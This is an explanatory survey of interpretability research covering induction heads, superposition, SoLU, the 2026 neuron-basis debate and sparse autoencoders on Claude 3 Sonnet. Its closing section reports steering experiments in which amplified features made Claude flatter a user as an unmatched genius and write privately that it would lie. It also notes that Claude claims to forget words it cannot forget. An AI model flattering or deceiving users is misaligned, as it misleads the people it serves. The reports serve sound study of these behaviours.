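Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed heads from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated two letters and "Bar" if they were random. After ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads that scored highest on prefix matching lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it only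 to 85.9%. Without the top 3%, it was close to guessing. On ordinary language tasks, removing these heads took away most of the benefit of examples.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) complicates this result by describing a different kind of head, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in a prompt, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that representation to a model's activations can make the model do the task without any useful examples. Some of these function-vector heads are also induction heads, but others show no induction pattern on random tokens.

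Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer. The top 2% of heads of each kind had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But heads that scored well on one measure tended to score fairly well on the other, so removing heads identified as induction heads could also remove heads that carry function vectors.

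To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

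Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova. In their letter task, the right label is always in the prompt, so a model can get it by copying. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from the function-vector research, where a model often has to produce a word that the prompt doesn't contain. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division within induction. Some heads copy single tokens and are vital for repeating nonsense, while others copy whole words or concepts and handle tasks such as translation. Without the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

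### Training models that copy less

Yin and Steinhardt also followed models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, in which case it would still be important.

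*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested how much other abilities depend on copying. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted, so training did little to reward copying. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in an ordinary model, and the sudden change did not occur.

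The model with weakened induction still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. It also developed function-vector heads. These results show that the phase change is not a precondition for this kind of learning. Some weak induction remained, however, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out induction as a stepping stone to it, and the main results come from one training run per model.

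The same experiment helps explain what the 2022 score measures. The score got worse over training in the model that rarely copied, even though that model could do few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only on tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden change.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reported evidence for a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. They identified the training samples that contributed most to the formation of induction heads, many of them repetitive LaTeX or XML. Removing these samples delayed the formation of the heads, repeating them sped it up, and in-context learning changed in the same direction each time. However, the retrained models had at most 160 million parameters, and induction heads matter most in very small models.

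The interpretability team returned to in-context learning in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for September 2025. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the features active in English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences of a matching pair shared more features than the first sentences, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. The model therefore seems to build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. The note doesn't mention induction heads or test the 2022 claim, but it describes a change over the course of a text that copying alone wouldn't obviously produce.

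### What still stands

The claim holds up well for small attention-only models, and so does the link between the phase change and learning to copy. The claim no longer looks right as an explanation of few-shot learning in larger models. It is still unclear whether induction heads account for most of the fall in loss over a long text in large models. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this fall more than removing function-vector heads did, but the difference shrank as models grew.

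The answer also depends on what counts as an induction head. Most of these studies selected heads by how well they match exact tokens, but Luger and colleagues found that this score doesn't track looser matching. The 2022 hypothesis covered both kinds, so tests that remove only the heads best at exact matching may underestimate the support for it.

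## Superposition and why single neurons were hard to read, 2022

By 2022 the interpretability team could explain much of what attention heads do, but not what most MLP neurons in a language model represent. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compared a model's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for. The team's algebra for attention-only models had avoided this problem, but couldn't handle MLP layers.

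The team suspected that most of these neurons seemed polysemantic because of superposition. A network with more useful features than neurons can still give each feature its own direction if the directions overlap somewhat. Two mathematical facts make this plausible. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. And when only a few features are active at once, they can often be recovered from far fewer numbers than there are features. If networks represent features this way, each neuron takes part in many features, and studying neurons one at a time won't make them readable.

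Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a network has no more features than neurons and keeps the features at right angles to one another, but their directions don't line up with individual neurons.

### Changing the model to make neurons readable

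The team's first remedy, in June 2022, was to train a different kind of model. Many transformers at the time used a non-linear function called GeLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced this number with a softmax over the whole layer and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

*SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)*

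The softmax in SoLU lets a strongly active neuron suppress the others. SoLU leaves four neurons with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged, but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature on one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over several neurons loses most of it.

With this change alone, SoLU models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team then added layer normalisation after the SoLU, and the loss in performance disappeared. Each SoLU model, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), now performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

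To test whether the neurons had become more readable, some of the paper's authors rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes reading about 20 text snippets that made it fire strongly. The rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

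In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60. Elhage and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. The normalisation step accounted for some of the increase, because a 16-layer model with that step but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model.

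The readable neurons gave the team its first real view into MLP layers. Many neurons in early layers put words back together from tokens, or recognised a token in a particular language. Separate neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Middle layers had more abstract neurons, including one for numbers that count people. Neurons in late layers often turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers". In a one-layer model, the team could check these interpretations against the weights, because each neuron's effect on the logits is linear apart from the final normalisation. The team confirmed, for example, that a neuron that fired on base64, a way of encoding data as text, made random-looking mixed-case strings more likely.

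### Superposition hidden by normalisation

The normalisation step had a side effect. If SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, the layer's whole output may be small, and normalisation then enlarges it again. The denominator of the softmax cancels out completely:

*LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))*

The model could therefore keep features in superposition at low activations, where someone looking only at the strongest activations would miss them. To check this, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. After normalisation, far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word. The author knew which examples were which, so bias is possible, but the team thought the effect was too striking to dismiss.

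Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to read and may have made others harder, but they still considered it an improvement. They also saw the normalisation result as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition, because performance recovered once the model could use superposition again.

The team later lost confidence in the rating method. The team had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments cast doubt on this, at least for models designed to make neurons appear to have one meaning at high activations. The percentages therefore measure how often a neuron's strongest activations share a theme, which is a weaker property than having a single meaning.

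### A network small enough to check

Real networks have no answer key listing their features, so nobody could look one up to see whether it was in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, published that September, made an answer key by inventing the features themselves. Their model squeezes n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

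*h = Wx*

*x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)*

The list x holds the features' values. Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

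*L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²*

Importance reflects that some features help a real model's predictions more than others. Sparsity reflects that most features are absent most of the time. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King.

When a model has two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If they are always present, the model stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

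The same model without ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions. Its loss is roughly proportional to a sum of two parts:

*Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², where i and j differ*

The first part falls when the model stores a feature at full strength. The second is the cost of interference, which arises whenever two directions are not at right angles. For an input in which only feature i is active, at its maximum value, ReLU changes the interference part to:

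*Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)², where i and j differ*

If two feature directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative, and ReLU removes the interference by setting it to zero. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps. Interference then causes errors mostly when several features are active at once, which is rare when features are sparse.

### Two features in one dimension

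The smallest case has two equally important features and a single dimension. Each feature is present with probability p and, when present, takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model can store one feature perfectly and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions.

If it gives up on one, its best guess is that feature's average, p/2. The expected squared error is the variance:

*cost of dropping one = p/3 − p²/4*

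If it stores both with no bias, then h = x₁ − x₂, and it recovers ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is present, both answers are exactly right. When both are present, which happens with probability p², each answer is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6, and there are two errors, so:

*cost of sharing = p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3*

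Sharing is cheaper when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

| Chance that each feature is present | Cost of dropping one | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 80% | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

When each feature is present 10% of the time, dropping one produces about nine times as much mean squared error as sharing. A well-chosen bias can only reduce the error from sharing, so it could raise the crossover above 4/7 but not lower it. Without ReLU, storing both features at full strength in opposite directions would produce at least twice as much error as dropping one, however rare the features were.

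As p falls, the loss for each arrangement changes smoothly, but where the two losses cross, the best arrangement switches abruptly from giving one feature its own dimension to placing two features in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change. They trained ten models at each setting, varying the sparsity of the features and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The second feature was either missing, in superposition or alone in the dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The trained models closely matched the boundaries the team had calculated.

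### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see what happens with more features, the team trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. It measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

*Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²*

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the model stores feature i, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction, including itself. Two features in opposite directions get 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension each. In a triangle, each feature has an overlap of −½ with the two others, so it gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds.

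These values might have fallen gradually as features became sparser, but they clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a geometric shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

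Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel one another. A model with 30 dimensions contains many such shapes, each in its own dimensions at right angles to the others, so a feature interferes only with the few other features in its shape.

The team thought there was a good chance this geometry, which seemed "too elegant to be true", was partly a quirk of the toy model. Features in real networks differ in importance and often occur together, and the team had no full theory of such cases. In one test, the team made one feature in a pentagon rarer than the others. The pentagon stretched at first. Once the feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out.

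Features that occur together tended to be at right angles, or side by side if there wasn't room. With even less room, the model merged them into one. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions. So if superposition exists in real networks, the features that share a neuron may not be random. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 would fit this pattern if cats and cars seldom appear in the same picture.

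### Computation and adversarial examples

Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, rather than only store and retrieve it. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When features were sparse, the networks used polysemantic neurons to handle more features than this method allows. This led the team to hypothesize more broadly that a real network behaves like a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

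The toy models also suggested a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network go badly wrong. Without superposition, an attacker can disturb the model's estimate of a feature only by changing that feature, but with superposition the attacker can also make tiny changes to many other features whose directions overlap with it. Leaving aside the bias and ReLU, the most damaging change of size ε shifts the estimate of a feature of length one by ε/√Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the fraction of a dimension the feature has. A feature with a quarter of a dimension is therefore twice as easy to disturb as one with its own dimension. In the team's experiments, vulnerability rose as superposition formed and tracked the number of features per dimension. The team called its evidence preliminary, and the experiments do not show how much superposition contributes to adversarial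 examples in real networks.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition:

- Train models that don't have it.
- Leave the model as it is, and afterwards find a list of directions, longer than the number of neurons, that describes its features.
- Change the model so that some superposition remains but the directions are easier to find.

SoLU had been an attempt to avoid superposition during training, which the team then expected to be easier than untangling it later. But the toy models showed that a model without superposition has to give up features it could have stored. The team chose to untangle superposition after training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features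 from a large dictionary.

Even after researchers find the directions, some connections between overlapping features exist only because of the overlap and have no useful function. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) described these false connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general. The team traced one answer at a time mainly to avoid them.

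### The return to neurons in 2026

For several years, most researchers treated neurons as the wrong unit of study. But in January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

In October, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a broader criticism. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had found. *Zoom In* had presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons, for later neurons to read back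 out. But according to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. This raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found coarser concepts in the small ones, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger model has neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack unrelated features together.

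For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and the audits count each sign separately as a "pole". About 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata explains most of the apparent polysemanticity as a neuron expanding from one pattern to neighbouring ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

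These numbers are very different from earlier ones. Cammarata notes that Bricken and colleagues had given the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 points out of 14. The models, the methods and the standard all changed in between. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing, and advises against treating it as precise.

A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November and addressed the problem of weak activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If weak activations have so little effect, it matters less that they are hard to interpret. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage.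 It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

On 23 November, Anthropic's alignment blog published a related argument, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by two Anthropic researchers, one of them in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and how it affects the model's output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases its vector promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and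 for the apostle, though the neuron would seem polysemantic to someone who studied only its inputs.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. These results make neurons easier to use, but they don't show that the older observations were wrong, because a neuron that adds "John" for several unrelated reasons still fires on unrelated inputs.

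In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, with no extra training, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

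### Replies and open problems

Other researchers still find the older view accurate. In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues described polysemanticity as widespread in language-model neurons and built a system of several AI agents to separate a neuron's different meanings. They were not responding to Cammarata's essay, which came later.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, the toy models' storage results could apply to real transformers even though most neurons are readable, but it would count against the more ambitious hypothesis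 that MLP layers simulate much larger ones.

In the most direct reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) noted that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model and repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep loss within the same 2.9% limit, but the number they needed still grew. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

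A 2.9% rise in loss may not be small either. In the SoLU experiments, losses ranged from 1.6 to 3 nats, and a change of 0.01 nats was equivalent to changing a model's size by about 5%. At that rate, a 2.9% rise would be like making the model a fifth to a third smaller. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the weak activations still contribute noticeably to the model's performance.

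Goodfire's model also sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting of tokens, though the same may not be true of Goodfire's. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that labelling all of GPT-3's millions of neurons would still not give an overall picture of the model. In 2026, researchers studying neurons have explained fairly contained things, such as how a model recalls a fact or which neurons produce a behaviour that was trained into it. They have not yet used readable neurons to explain a complex behaviour, such as how a model works through a long problem.

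## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders, 2023 and 2024

After its work on toy models, the team kept trying to train language models without superposition. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but Bricken and colleagues found that a neuron could still respond to unrelated things.

The team gave an example to explain why. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Training favours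 the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss. The team concluded that changes to the architecture would never produce a language model in which every neuron has one meaning.

Instead, it left the model unchanged and trained a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first layer, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

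*fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)*

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, and bᵢ is a bias that can act as a threshold. Because of the ReLU, each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

*x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ*

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i in the model's activations, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

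*loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|*

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all the active features, weighted by λ. It includes the length |dᵢ| because otherwise the SAE could make every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ very long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and almost eliminate the penalty. This form of the loss comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In 2023 the team had instead fixed every direction at length one.

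The SAE learns its features during training, without researchers specifying them in advance. Researchers then work out what each one represents, mostly by reading the texts that activate it.

To see how an SAE can recover more features than there are dimensions, suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other:

*d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)*

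Suppose also that the encoder uses these same directions and has no biases, and that every active feature has strength 1.

| Features active in the model | Activation x | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | What the SAE recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the two negative overlaps and the recovery is exact. When two are active, they partly cancel each other, and both come back at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel completely and leave the same activation as when none are active, so no encoder could tell the two cases apart. The method therefore depends on the features being sparse.

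The penalty matters because there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. In this example, feature strengths of (2, 1, 1) give the same result as (1, 0, 0), since equal amounts of all three features sum to zero. The penalty is 4λ for the first solution and λ for the second, so training favours the sparse one.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active, an effect called shrinkage. If only the first feature is active, with a true strength of 1, and the SAE gives it the strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, f would be 0.9 instead of 1. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

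Mathematicians have stronger methods for finding sparse dictionaries, but Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the model itself can't recover from its activations. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the model is.

### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

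The first full demonstration came in October 2023, on a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion of the MLP layer's activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. It excluded from its overall analysis 168 features that never fired in a sample of 100 million examples and another 292 that fired less than once in a million. Hoagy Cunningham and others outside Anthropic had independently used the same approach and published shortly before. Cunningham later co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

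One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which is easy to test for because a program can recognise the characters. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on several examples of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature fired there instead.

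The team trained the SAE only on the MLP layer's activations, without information about how the model used them, so the feature's effect on the model's predictions is an independent check. The feature raises the logits of Arabic characters, and when the team subtracted it from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The team searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found just one snippet of Arabic, so someone who studied this model neuron by neuron would probably not have noticed that it represents Arabic script. The team also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start. Using a new SAE, they found an Arabic feature in it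 whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first feature's.

### Scoring features and neurons blind

The team chose the Arabic feature, and three others for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, because they were easy to check. To assess typical features, co-author Adam Jermyn scored a mixture of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The SoLU ratings had considered only the strongest activations, but Jermyn saw examples from the whole range and scored each level of activation separately, 412 in all. The score reflected how confident he was in the explanation, how specific it was, and whether the examples and the effects on the logits fitted it.

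The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything scoring above 8 quite interpretable. Scores were lower where activations were weak.

Only one person did the rating, and that person had helped write the paper, but a larger automated test gave a similar result. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether that feature or neuron made particular tokens more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

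### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries break broad features into narrower ones. The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, and the SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit feature differs mostly in not predicting another digit, because the tokeniser would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.

The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the team decoded the strings that activated it. These were encoded ordinary text, unlike the strings that activated the other two features. Nobody on the team had expected the model to make this distinction, and a researcher testing only for concepts chosen in advance would probably have missed it.

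Splitting also explained some features that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as the letter "P" at the start of a word. The MLP layer should hardly be needed for that, since the direct path from input to output already handles single tokens. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many features, each for "P" in a particular context. One large dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the".

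Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would find, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes that set. If so, choosing exactly the right dictionary size isn't very important.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model stores very little knowledge, and a major concern in 2023 was that the method would be impractical for large models. In May 2024 the team reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, which brings together features that are spread across several of them.

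The cost of training an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. In smaller runs, the team found that the loss fell in a predictable way as it spent more computation, and it used this pattern to choose the number of steps for the largest run. It then trained three dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left | Features for San Francisco |
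|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A dead feature is one that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column shows how one "San Francisco" feature splits in the larger dictionaries. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

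For 82% of a random sample of features, even the most similar neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also explained randomly chosen features better than randomly chosen neurons. The 2026 research that found most neurons readable studied different models and used different standards, so it doesn't directly contradict this comparison.

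### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated about a thousand of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 to 3, and judged the strong ones highly consistent with that description. The feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It also fired on descriptions of the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

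The team steered the model by "clamping" features, which means holding them at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic demonstrated this effect publicly with Golden Gate Claude. The result shows that the feature's direction has a specific effect on the model, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, because the clamped value is far outside the normal range.

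### Features for code errors and arithmetic

The team noticed another feature because it fired on "rihgt", a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of misspellings. It also fired on division by zero and on calls with invalid inputs. The team concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

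When the researchers clamped the feature to a high value, Claude invented an error message for a program that worked. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the program correctly, though this last result was sensitive to the prompt's exact wording.

A feature for addition fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When this feature was clamped on, Claude answered 3 for a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and said that the function returned the sum.

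The team also used the features to get a first look at intermediate steps in the model's computation. They asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the answer "Sacramento" rather than "Albany". The five largest contributions came from features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, so a researcher who looked only at the most active features would have missed them. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

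### Features for sycophancy and deception

The team also looked for features related to ways a model could cause harm, and found one that responds to sycophantic praise. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that it was an old idiom. When the team set the feature to five times its maximum observed activation, Claude called the user an unmatched genius.

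Several features concern deception. When researchers clamped a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote in its private notes that it would lie to the user. In another experiment, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude normally says it has forgotten, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this reply. When the researchers clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. Amplifying a feature for honesty had the same effect.

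Templeton and colleagues thought that the existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A model can represent lying without being likely to lie, and any wide range of training text will include many stories about betrayal and flattery. The important question is when the features become active, which the paper did not establish. It also did not show that any of the features were useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

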